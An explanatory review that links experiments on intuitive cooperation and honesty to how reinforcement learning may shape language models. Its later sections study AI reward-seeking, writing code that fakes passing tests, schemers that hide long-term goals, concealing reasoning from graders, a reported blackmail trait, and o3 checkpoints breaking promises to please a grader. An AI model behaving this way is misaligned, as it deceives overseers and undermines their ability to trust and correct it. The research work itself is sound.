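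In the replication, 21 laboratories in 12 countries tested 3,596 students, using a protocol Rand helped design. Across all participants, students under time pressure contributed 0.4 points less than those who had to wait (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9). Among students who followed the timing instructions, those under pressure contributed 10.4 points more. The two analyses differ because 66% of the students under pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the others failed to wait. At the laboratory in Allahabad, India, only eight of 88 students met the deadline.

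### Why the late answers matter

Leaving out late answers can create a difference between groups even if the deadline has no effect. Suppose that, whatever the instructions, a third of people decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and contribute 54%. Under time pressure, only the quick deciders meet the deadline, so the average among those who comply is 70%. Nearly everyone told to wait can comply, so the average in that group is about 59%, almost 11 points lower.

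The replication looks much like this example. Since the two full groups contributed nearly the same amount, the late students must have contributed about six points less than those who had to wait. If time pressure made the punctual students more generous, it must also have made the late ones less generous. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that the late students would then have had to deliberate more than the students told to think carefully. They consider selection the simpler explanation.

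Including everyone preserves the random assignment, but it can understate a real effect if few people follow the instructions. About 34% of students under pressure answered within ten seconds, compared with 7.5% of those told to wait, so the deadline produced fast answers in about 27% of people. If it affected only them, the confidence interval allows an increase of up to seven points in their contributions. This rough estimate is not from the replication.

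Even that probably favors the hypothesis too much, because the deadline also sped up people who missed it. Outside Allahabad, average decision times were about 12 to 15 seconds under time pressure and 22 to 34 seconds with the delay.

Rand acknowledged that the result raised "important questions about the existence of a causal effect" (Medical Xpress, 2017), but he argued from further analyses that selection did not explain all of the difference among participants who answered on time. Mosleh and Rand cite a later preregistered study that solved the problem of late answers and found more cooperation under time pressure. In *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, Capraro (2019) describes one solution, which is letting participants practice on other games until they are used to answering quickly.

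### The effect in larger collections of studies

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with a total of 17,647 participants. The studies used deadlines, distracting tasks, tiring exercises or instructions to follow one's intuition. In games where defecting always earned more, people cooperated 17.3% more, in relative terms, when the experiment favored intuition. In games where cooperating could earn them more, cooperation did not differ significantly.

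Bear and Rand's model predicts this pattern for dual-process cooperators, who deliberate only to find safe opportunities to defect. The result for games where cooperation could serve a player's own interest is less secure, because it rests on only 16 studies with 2,220 participants, compared with 51 studies and 15,850 participants for games where it could not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*.

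Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, repeated the analysis with 91 experiments in which defecting always earned more, this time including people who had not followed the instructions. The estimates have changed as follows:

| Evidence | Extra cooperation, everyone included | Extra cooperation, only those who complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory study, 2012 | 8.6 points | 15.3 points |
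| Time-pressure studies in the 2016 meta-analysis | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 21-laboratory replication, 2017 | −0.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 91 experiments, all methods, 2019 | 3.1 points | not given |
| The same without emotion instructions | 1.6 points | not given |

The last row leaves out experiments that told people to rely on emotion, which had significantly larger effects than the rest. Capraro warns that people given this instruction may do whatever they think the emotional choice is supposed to be. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022) reports that another meta-analysis attributed the whole effect to such prompts. Rand's estimate without these experiments is still statistically significant (p = 0.009), so the dispute is now over whether the remaining effect is very small or zero.

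Contributions in the replication typically had a standard deviation of about 36 points, so an experiment would need about 16,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.6 points. That is more than four times as many as the replication had.

The effect is also much smaller than the complete switch from cooperation to defection that the model predicts. However, ten-second limits surely don't separate intuition from deliberation cleanly. Capraro points out that participants can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions, and that ten seconds may be long enough to deliberate. The small effect could therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the experiments barely changed how people think.

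The wider evidence doesn't support a general intuition to be generous. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 22 experiments on altruism with more than 12,000 participants and found an average effect very close to zero. In the 2023 revision of his review, Capraro concludes that intuition favors self-preservation: people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so would put themselves at risk), and dislike getting less than others. The 2026 review *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* supports a similar conclusion.

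### Trusting people and experienced players

The average effect could be small even if the effect is large in people who should have cooperative intuitions. Rand and Kraft-Todd looked for such an effect in a public goods game with 963 Americans on the online labor market Mechanical Turk. Each had 40 cents to contribute or keep. The analysis of timing included the 7% who broke the time limits.

Time pressure had no significant effect on average, but it raised contributions by 11.7 cents, or 29% of the endowment, among people who had never played such games and who trusted others more than the median participant did. However, only 15% of participants were new to these games, and the main analysis used the 395 people who faced the dilemma and understood it, so this finding probably rests on fewer than 30 people.

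The 21-laboratory replication doesn't support it. Time pressure lowered contributions by a statistically insignificant 2.2 points among the 2,000 students with no experience of similar studies, and the effect was no larger in more trusting students. However, the replication did not test exactly the same combination, since it did not report how trust mattered among inexperienced students with the late answers included.

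Rand and Kraft-Todd also multiplied some groups' contributions by six instead of two. Each cent contributed then returned 1.5 cents to the contributor, so even a selfish person would do best by giving everything. Time pressure made no difference in these groups either, as the hypothesis predicts.

### When thinking makes people more cooperative

Deliberation should increase cooperation where people have to work out that cooperating benefits them. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had 206 people play one round with each of 20 computer-controlled partners. About half also had to classify a continuous series of tones, which made it harder to think about the game. This group cooperated less than the others (p = 0.008), although the effect was small.

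Given the payoffs, this does not look like evidence against cooperative intuitions. Half of the partners cooperated. A participant who cooperated gained 10 cents with these partners and lost 10 with the rest, for an average of zero. A participant who defected gained 20 cents with cooperative partners and nothing with the rest, for an average of 10. But cooperative partners always punished defection by taking away 10 to 90 cents. If they took 50 on average, a defector lost an average of 15 cents per round.

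Participants without the tones seem to have learned this, since they cooperated more in the second half of the experiment. Those with the tones showed no significant increase. The participants resembled the models' dual-process attenders or dual-process defectors, who can discover by deliberating that cooperation is in their interest. Dual-process cooperators would have cooperated just as often while distracted.

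The distraction also made cooperative participants less likely to punish partners who had defected. If people value punishing free riders, as the vigilantes in Kido and Takezawa's simulations do, this experiment suggests they don't act on that value automatically.

Costa and colleagues found the opposite effect in 112 Portuguese students who played a long repeated prisoner's dilemma. Time pressure appeared to increase cooperation during the first 50 rounds. The two studies suggest that knowing whether cooperation can benefit the cooperator isn't enough to predict how deliberation affects it. People's initial expectations and how much they still have to learn probably matter too.

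### Carrying a habit into a new game

Measuring what intuition favors doesn't show where the intuition came from, so Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, gave participants different experiences of cooperation. Some played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted long enough to make cooperation advantageous, while others played short ones in which it wasn't. Everyone then played one-shot games in which neither group could gain by being generous.

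Participants who had played the long games first were more prosocial in the one-shot games. This supports the spillover that Bear and Rand describe. It is stronger evidence than a survey would be because the researchers chose which environment people experienced. In a survey, people who live among cooperators may differ from others in many other ways.

Peysakhovich and Rand describe the result as internalization, but the participants behaved more as if they had a default response that deliberation could override. Rand and Kraft-Todd report that the earlier games influenced people who relied on rules of thumb but not those who were more deliberative. Someone who had come to value cooperation for its own sake should keep cooperating in the new game even after deliberating. A laboratory session is also a short time to acquire a value, though it may be long enough to form a habit or an expectation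 about other people.

*Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* reports a study in which people came to the laboratory twice and divided money with anonymous strangers, where generosity earned no reward and had no effect on their reputation. This experience reduced intuitive cooperation, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. The result suggests that at least some of the generosity of first-time participants comes from habits formed in everyday life.

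### Why fast cooperation is not enough

Suppose the next experiment finds a large effect of time pressure. It would still not show that people have internalized a norm, because several kinds of people cooperate when they are in a hurry:

| Kind of person | Hurried | After realizing that defection is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Internalizer | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Default with override | Cooperates | Defects |
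| Cautious calculator | Cooperates if in doubt | Defects |
| Someone who thinks contributing earns more | Cooperates | Defects, once the mistake is clear |

Participants in these experiments often misunderstand the payoffs. In Rand and Kraft-Todd's experiment, 32% of participants answered at least one question about the payoffs incorrectly, and more than a third of the students in the replication failed similar questions.

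A drop in cooperation after deliberation would be evidence against internalization, at least in the people who changed their minds, so the group that had time to think is more informative. Capraro proposes a general version of the social heuristics hypothesis in which people who deliberate choose an equilibrium of the game they are playing. In the public goods game, people who care only about their own money would then contribute nothing.

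Students in the replication who had to wait contributed between 50% and 80% of their money on average, depending on the laboratory, even though their instructions said that they would lose money by contributing and that nobody could respond to their decision. Among those who also answered the questions about the payoffs correctly, the averages ranged from 44% to 85%.

This is a bigger problem for Bear and Rand's model than the missing effect of time pressure. The contributions fit Myrseth and Wollbrant's view that many people help even when they know they have nothing to gain.

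They don't prove it, though. People may not think much during a ten-second wait. The slider for choosing a contribution started in the middle, which may have encouraged people to give about half. Students may also have wanted to look good to the researchers, or felt that they might meet the others in the room again, as Delton and colleagues' theory would suggest. Some people contribute only because they expect others to, so they may have internalized a norm of fairness but not one of unconditional cooperation.

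### When nobody can check

In die-roll experiments, individual participants can't be caught lying. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had participants roll a die and report the result. A report of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing. Nobody else saw the roll, so the researchers could detect lying only in the group as a whole.

Anyone who reported a six gave up money they could have had without any risk. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so multiplying the share of sixes by six gives the share of honest people. Between 6% and 7% of reports were sixes, which implies about 39% of participants were fully honest. About 20% lied as much as they could, as calculators would. Others lied only partly, for example by reporting a four. A calculator certain of not being caught would have no reason to stop there, and an internalizer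 would not lie at all. Partial liars may want to seem honest to the researchers or to themselves.

These results come closer to testing internalization than the time-pressure experiments do, because participants had as long as they liked to notice that lying was safe. As in the wallet experiment, many people followed the norm anyway. The amounts were small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

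Honesty doesn't seem to be a general default either. Nils Köbis and colleagues combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants in *Intuitive honesty versus dishonesty* (2019). Favoring intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46% when the lie harmed nobody in particular, but had no significant effect when it harmed a specific person. So at least some people need deliberation to keep the norm when a lie has no specific victim. This is the reverse of a cooperative default with a selfish override, and none of the models with a single intuitive response to all games predicts it.

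### Choosing not to look

Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game predicts that people will avoid calculating when others can see them do it. Jillian Jordan and colleagues, including Hoffman and Rand, tested this in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). Participants decided whether to help someone at their own expense. In one experiment, they could first check how much helping would cost them. In another, the researchers measured how long they took to decide. Other participants then decided how much money to entrust to them.

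People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Helpers who had not calculated were trusted more than those who had, and they proved more trustworthy with the money entrusted to them.

Looking up a cost takes the same effort with or without an audience, so the effect of being observed is hard to explain if people skip calculation only to save effort. The effect supports the envelope game, but it also means that people avoided looking partly for show. Some people who helped without looking in public would have looked in private, so even helping without looking doesn't show that someone has internalized the norm.

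The trustworthiness result is more favorable to Frank's theory than Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments were. Helpers who had not calculated returned more of the money they held for someone else than those who had, although keeping all of it was the selfish choice. Helping without calculating was therefore an informative signal of how people would treat a partner. Whether not calculating benefits people in the long run depends on how much extra trust it brings and how often it leads them to help when the sacrifice is too great.

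## Whether reinforcement learning rewards reasoning about the grader

Reinforcement learning, which shapes part of a large language model's behavior, resembles natural selection. The model attempts many tasks, and whatever produced high scores becomes more likely. This might favor a model that keeps a norm out of habit or because it values the norm. It might also favor *reward-seeking*, in which a model chooses actions according to what it believes the grader rewards, not what users or developers want. When a reward-seeking model keeps a norm, it practices calculated compliance, with the grader as the observer.

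### How training selects behavior

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, they train it to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a computer program, and a grader assigns the attempt a reward. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

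In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

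Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. They treat each pairing of a task with a possible answer as a member of a population. Let z measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes the probability of that answer. The average of z after the update is the old average of ωz. Since ω averages 1,

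change in average z = Cov(ω, z)

If 10% of answers show a trait and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely, 12% show it afterward. Under the equation, a trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself, as long as answers with it tend to score higher for some other reason. Similarly, in Gintis's model, a norm that lowers individual fitness can spread because it accompanies useful ones. Like Gintis, Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

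In one demonstration, researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint. The grader rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect. The model was probably weak enough at arithmetic that following a fairly reliable hint earned more reward than calculating did.

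The full equation has a second term, for traits that can change while the answer stays the same. An honest answer is honest whichever version of the model wrote it, but a later version might write it for a different reason. Soubki and colleagues find this term hard to interpret, and they removed it from their experiment on internal features by freezing the part of the model where they measured those features. Training's effect on a model's conduct is therefore easier to follow than its effect on the reasons behind that conduct.

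### Where the comparison with evolution fails

The main elements of the evolutionary models have rough counterparts in training:

| Evolutionary models | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Reward, relative to other attempts at the same task |
| Reproduction or imitation | Updates to the model |
| Mutation | Randomness in how the model writes each attempt |
| Effort of deliberating | Length of reasoning, if training penalizes it |
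| Chance that others observe a violation | Chance that the grader detects it and lowers the reward |

Reinforcement learning lacks several of the things that protected internalizers. In the envelope game, a player who looks inside the envelope loses their partner. The equivalent of looking is reasoning about the grader, and a grader that scores only the final answer can neither detect this reasoning nor end the interaction. Developers could penalize such reasoning wherever it appears in the model's written thoughts, but the model might then learn not to write it down, which would amount to looking in secret.

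Kido and Takezawa's agents came to care about norms only because groups competed. Reinforcement learning also lacks this competition between groups. Each attempt competes with other attempts by the same model at the same task.

Other differences favor internalization. Most of the evolutionary models start with few or no internalizers, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a model that already has a character of sorts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how this starting point affects the outcome and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A behavior has to occur before a grader can reward it, so common behaviors have an advantage over rare ones that would receive the same reward.

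The starting character can also be hard to change. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced several traits of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning. They attribute two of these, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the example answers. Having a different model answer some small sets of prompts removed the trait, but leaving those prompts out did not. This looks more like children learning norms from their parents in Gintis's model than like selection by reward.

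Finally, unlike in natural selection, developers choose what to reward, so they can reward a model for keeping a norm even when breaking it would have completed the task faster. OpenAI reports that rewarding a chosen set of beneficial traits improved alignment more broadly, and Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. Both methods need a grader that can recognize the traits.

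### When it pays to think about the grader

Bear and Rand's formula for the deliberation threshold, T = c(1 − p), gives a rough idea of when reasoning about the grader increases reward. In AI training, p is the share of graded episodes in which breaking a norm lowers the reward, and c is what the AI gains by breaking it in the others. Applying the formula this way is an inference from Bear and Rand's model, and nobody has tested it.

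A model that repairs programs might earn 0.8 on average for an honest repair, because some repairs fail. It can also write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results. This earns 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, so c is 0.2. If the grader catches it 95% of the time, T is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. If training subtracts 0.001 for every 1,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of reasoning, the model gains by using up to 10,000 tokens to find out whether this grader would catch it.

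That assumes the model never misjudges the grader. If it judges correctly with probability y, thinking is worth

0.01y − 0.76(1 − y)

where 0.76 is the share of strict graders, 0.95, times the 0.8 that the model loses when one catches it. This is positive only if y is above 98.7%. A model that is right 95% of the time earns more by always writing an honest repair, even if thinking takes no effort. Here too, better judgment alone could make calculation worthwhile.

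If every grader catches the shortcut, p is 1 and T is zero. A model gains nothing by calculating, and it saves effort by going straight to the honest repair. This seems ideal for internalization, except that training differs from Bear and Rand's model when nobody grades an episode. In their model, an agent that defects in a one-shot game keeps c, which increases its fitness. When a language model breaks a norm in an ungraded episode, no update follows, so training selects neither for nor against what it did. A model that keeps the norm everywhere therefore earns the same reward as one that keeps it only when it expects a grader, apart from any effort the second spends on checking.

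Calculation is much more valuable when graders disagree. Suppose 70% of graders reward short answers and 30% reward long ones, each giving 1 for the right length and 0 for the wrong one. A model that always answers briefly averages 0.7, while one that identifies the grader's preference 90% of the time and answers accordingly averages 0.9. The second model still comes out ahead if the penalty for its reasoning is less than 0.2, which is 20 times the limit in the programming example.

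However, not all such reasoning is reward-seeking. If the user's request says how long the answer should be, a model can get the length right by reading the request carefully. A model may also pick up cues out of habit, like Bear and Rand's dual-process attenders, without any idea of a grader. Reward-seeking earns more reward than careful reading or habit only where graders' criteria differ from what users asked for and the model can tell how.

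### Conduct in situations that training never reaches

A model's behavior in ungraded situations depends on how it generalizes. Gao and Wolitzky (2026) offer an economic model of this in *Training for Alignment*. A principal, such as a company or a parent, chooses which situations to train an agent in and what to make it do there. The agent then adopts new preferences, which guide it in all other situations, while in trained situations it does what it was trained to do. It chooses the preferences that minimize a weighted average of its losses under the old preferences and under the new ones.

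An example with squared losses, which is not from the paper, illustrates this. Suppose the agent's preferred action initially differs from the principal's by 1, training covers a fifth of all situations, and the agent gives its old and new preferences equal weight. If the principal trains the agent to do exactly the right thing, the difference in the other situations shrinks to 0.8. If the principal trains it to overshoot the right action by 0.55, that difference shrinks to 0.69. The principal's average loss is then 0.44 instead of 0.51, even though the agent no longer acts exactly right in the trained situations.

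Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training generally includes such overcorrection. But if the principal is more pessimistic about how training will generalize, undercorrecting or not training at all may be better. Flexible preferences help the principal when it knows which preferences the agent could end up with and these include the principal's own, but they can do harm otherwise.

In this model, training can produce real internalization in places where conduct earns no reward, because the agent's preferences adjust as a whole. The model assumes this adjustment and doesn't explain why an agent would change what it values instead of just learning where to behave.

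### Habits against a general strategy

*Physics of RL*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, examines when reinforcement learning would produce a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward. Training need not produce such a model, because in the extreme case a model could memorize a good action for every training environment (a kind of task together with its grader) without representing the concept of reward.

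The post describes a contest between two ways of earning reward. Let s be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward and acts on its conclusions. These attempts earn g on average, and the others earn h. The expected reward in an environment is

R = sg + (1 − s)h

The post calls g the reward-seeking skill and h the local skill, because h comes from habits that work in one environment but may be useless in others. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and all three can change. If each update changes the model in the direction that increases R fastest, then

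ds/dt = A·s²(1 − s)²(g − h)

dg/dt = B·s·g²(1 − g)²

dh/dt = C·(1 − s)·h²(1 − h)²

where A, B and C say how easily the model learns each thing. (These equations are a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, with different letters, and the numerical case below comes from the reconstruction.)

In the first equation, which resembles the replicator equation, reward-seeking spreads while it earns more reward than habit. In the other two, a skill improves only as often as the model uses it. A rare strategy therefore gets little practice, and a good habit can overtake it before it spreads. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage and habits improve slowly, or if it improves so quickly that it catches up.

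When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. Suppose reward-seeking and the skill it needs carry over completely, while local habits don't carry over at all. Then with N environments, A and B are N times as large, and C stays the same.

Suppose A, B and C each equal 1 in a single environment. At the start, the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.5, and the rest average 0.2.

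| Environments | Share of attempts that are reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to 1.01%, then falls |
| 10 | Rises to about 1.1%, then falls |
| 100 | Rises to more than 99% |

With one environment, local habits reach 0.5 after about 6.5 units of time. Reward-seeking has hardly spread by then, and it declines afterward because it earns less than the habits do. With 100 environments, a success in any one of them makes reward-seeking more likely in all of them, so it takes over after about three units, while habits still earn less than 0.3. The model then stops using its habits, so they stop improving.

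The outcome switches at a little over 30 environments. If the model starts by reasoning about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, the switch comes at a little over 300. The post reports the same kind of relationship. A plot of the number of environments needed against the starting share is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A takeover is therefore still possible when the model rarely thinks about reward at first, but it requires more varied training.

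The post also simulates up to 10,000 varied environments, where learning carries over less between environments that are less alike. More variety still favors reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and carries over at least as well as the local habits do.

Both conditions could fail. The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. For example, it assumes that improving at a task by habit doesn't help attempts that reason about reward, although a model that has worked out what the grader wants still has to do the task. The post notes that reward-seeking would be more likely to win if the local skill helped those attempts too. A reader replied that if reward-seeking just relies on the local skill, the extra reasoning isn't worth learning, and the model would do better to improve at the task. This reply depends on reasoning having a drawback,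 which the equations leave out. The post acknowledges the omission when it says that reward-seeking always does well in training if the model is intelligent enough, the reward is easy enough to infer and training doesn't penalize long reasoning.

### Van der Weij and colleagues' framework

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure such pressures in real training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They argue that debates about how training changes traits rest mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give both sides something in common to test. Developers who knew which pressure spread a harmful trait could also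 address the cause.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The numerical case above does not hold computation fixed. It gives each environment as much training as it would get alone, so 100 environments receive 100 times as much in total. The takeover may therefore have resulted from the amount of training rather than its variety.

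The reconstructed equations suggest that the variety of environments matters even when the total amount of training is fixed. If that training is split evenly among 100 environments, each local habit improves a hundredth as fast. A strategy that carries over completely, such as reward-seeking, improves as fast as before because practice in any environment counts. But the total still has to be large enough for a rare strategy to spread, and with too little training neither local habits nor reward-seeking develops much.

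Measuring a trait in this way can show that it spread during an update and which rewarded answers it accompanied. Under the Price equation, predicting later updates also requires knowing how the relationship between the trait and reward will change. Soubki and colleagues therefore present their equation as accounting, not a forecast. The prediction about variety needs assumptions about what carries over between environments, and these may hold for some models but not others. For example, *Physics of RL* cites reward-seeking reasoning that emerged in practice, whereas vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

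### Fitness-seekers and unused schemes

A calculating model might aim at something other than reward. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued for considering a wider class of *fitness-seekers*, models that pursue something closely tied to their own selection. Such a model might want a high score on the current task, want the training process to reinforce its present action, or want the developer to deploy it. Training or deployment decisions tend to favor the conduct these aims produce, so a model with any of them could do well.

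The distinction matters when the aims favor different actions. A model that pursues a high score gains nothing by behaving well when no grader is present. One that pursues deployment may behave well without a grader if it predicts that developers will read the transcript, and it may give up some reward to make a good impression on them.

A *schemer* has a long-term goal that its developers don't share, and it seeks reward during training only to preserve that goal until it can act on it. Schemers and fitness-seekers may earn the same reward in every episode. But Redwood Research argues that long-term scheming might weaken if the model never gets to use it.

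Based on the models in the earlier sections, this could happen in two ways. The first is through the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. In each episode, it has to get from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should earn a high score now, while a fitness-seeker starts from that conclusion. If the extra step takes 100 tokens and training subtracts 0.001 from the reward per 1,000 tokens, the schemer loses 0.0001 per episode. That pressure is very weak, but mistakes could make it stronger. A schemer that occasionally decides its goal calls for something other than a high score will lose reward whenever it acts on that decision.

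The second is drift, which also affected the rarely used responses in Mosleh and Rand's simulations. Reward doesn't maintain a long-term plan that never affects a model's actions in training, and updates for other purposes may gradually overwrite it. But drift can also leave a plan intact, especially if the model stores it in the same place as knowledge it uses.

Both arguments are weaker if the model uses the scheme regularly. If a model thinks about its long-term goal in every episode and scores highly *because* of that thought, training tends to reinforce the thought. Puria (2026), restating *Physics of RL* in *Puria's Shortform*, writes that highly rewarded behavior reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. Atrophy is therefore more plausible for a scheme that goes unused than for one that leads to high scores.

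A reader of *Physics of RL* suggests that a model might instead protect its goals only against what happens after training, by looking safe in the tests that determine whether developers deploy it. Such a model wouldn't have to think about the training reward, so training that selects against that thinking wouldn't remove its strategy. But if those tests are part of training, the model uses the strategy there, and a grader may reward it.

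### Why reward need not become the goal

The algorithm uses high scores to decide which computations to strengthen. This doesn't mean the model wants high scores, just as Bear and Rand's dual-process cooperators don't want to have descendants. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats an example by the AI researcher Alex Turner in which a robot gets reward for picking up trash. The computation that led to the rewarded action might be "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it," and the update strengthens that rule. It doesn't strengthen any thought about reward, because no such thought contributed to the action.

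*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a well-known AI that learned to drive a boat in circles because this scored highly, which its designers hadn't intended. The system had no concept of a grader, so it exploited the reward without seeking it. This example is a good argument against assuming that every trained system seeks reward.

In Meinke's other examples, a model could make a program pass its tests by writing the expected results into the code. One model considers this, suspects that a grader would catch it, and writes an honest program. Another decides that it would get away with it and cheats. Both are reward-seeking, although only the second does anything its designers would object to. A third model writes the honest program without considering the grader. Meinke says the first model behaves as intended, but not really for the right reasons. It practices calculated compliance,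 and its program looks the same as the third model's.

The third model may be an internalizer, but it may instead have a habit that lasts only as long as tasks resemble those in its training, or a default that it would override if it noticed an opportunity. Turner's argument explains how reward can produce habits without producing a desire for reward, but not how a habit becomes a value.

The argument also applies less well to language models than to the boat's AI. Language models have been trained on text about reinforcement learning and can reason about graders before being trained to do so. Some of their rewarded attempts may therefore include such reasoning, which an update can strengthen. In the reconstructed equations, s starts at exactly zero for the boat's AI and stays there, but it may start slightly above zero for a language model.

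But strategies other than reward-seeking also work in many environments. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The same is true of working out what the user wants and doing it. A model that has learned this during fine-tuning can apply it in new environments as easily as it could apply reasoning about the grader, so a variety of environments doesn't by itself favor either one.

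The advantage of reward-seeking over following users' wishes depends on how often graders depart from those wishes. Suppose that graders reward something else in 2% of episodes, and that a reward-seeking model earns 0.5 more in those episodes and the same in all others. Its average advantage is 0.01, compared with 0.3 over untrained habits in the numerical case. If the advantage stayed constant, reward-seeking would take 30 times as long to spread from the same starting share. If the extra reasoning lowered its reward by more than 0.01 per episode, reward-seeking would not spread at all.

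## Tests of why language models comply

As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims. To tell them apart, researchers have set up cases where the grader rewards something the developers don't want, rewarded good conduct to see how far it carries over to other situations, checked whether models notice when they are being tested, and read what models write while they reason.

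### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how much the models' behavior changed. They didn't want to rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognize it as a test. In their experiments, one model sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

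Their method therefore builds the belief into the model through training:

1. The researchers describe an invented world in which two authorities want opposite things. For example, the grader rewards one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership insists on another. In a second world, the preferences are swapped.
2. A language model expands each description into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. These describe what the authorities want but never how AI models respond, so there is no behavior to imitate.
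3. The researchers train two copies of the same model, one on each world's documents, to predict the text as in pretraining.
4. Both copies attempt the same tasks. If they differ, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

The test includes a second authority to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns only that graders reward a certain style may adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. Something similar happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote its code that way.

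To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader and the training did move it toward users.

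They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. This training increased the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' ways of cheating, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to cheat in those specific ways.

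### Breaking a promise to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results show what this kind of reinforcement learning can do on its own. They may not hold for a model that has also had safety training.

In tests of coding style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, the leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

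The researchers next used the method to test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table compares the results with what three simple kinds of model would do:

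| Model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Follows the leadership | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Has internalized honesty | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Early o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise 40% of the time | Breaks promise 24% of the time |
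| Late o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise 87% of the time | Breaks promise 9% of the time |

The late checkpoint resembles the model that follows the grader. Its beliefs about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68, compared with about two for the early checkpoint.

These percentages also limit how often the model could have kept its promise regardless of what it believed. For the late checkpoint, the limit is 13%, because it broke its promise in the other 87% of attempts when it thought the grader rewarded finishing. The early checkpoint kept its promise 60% of the time under one belief and 76% under the other, so it would have kept it under both in somewhere between 36% and 60% of attempts. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

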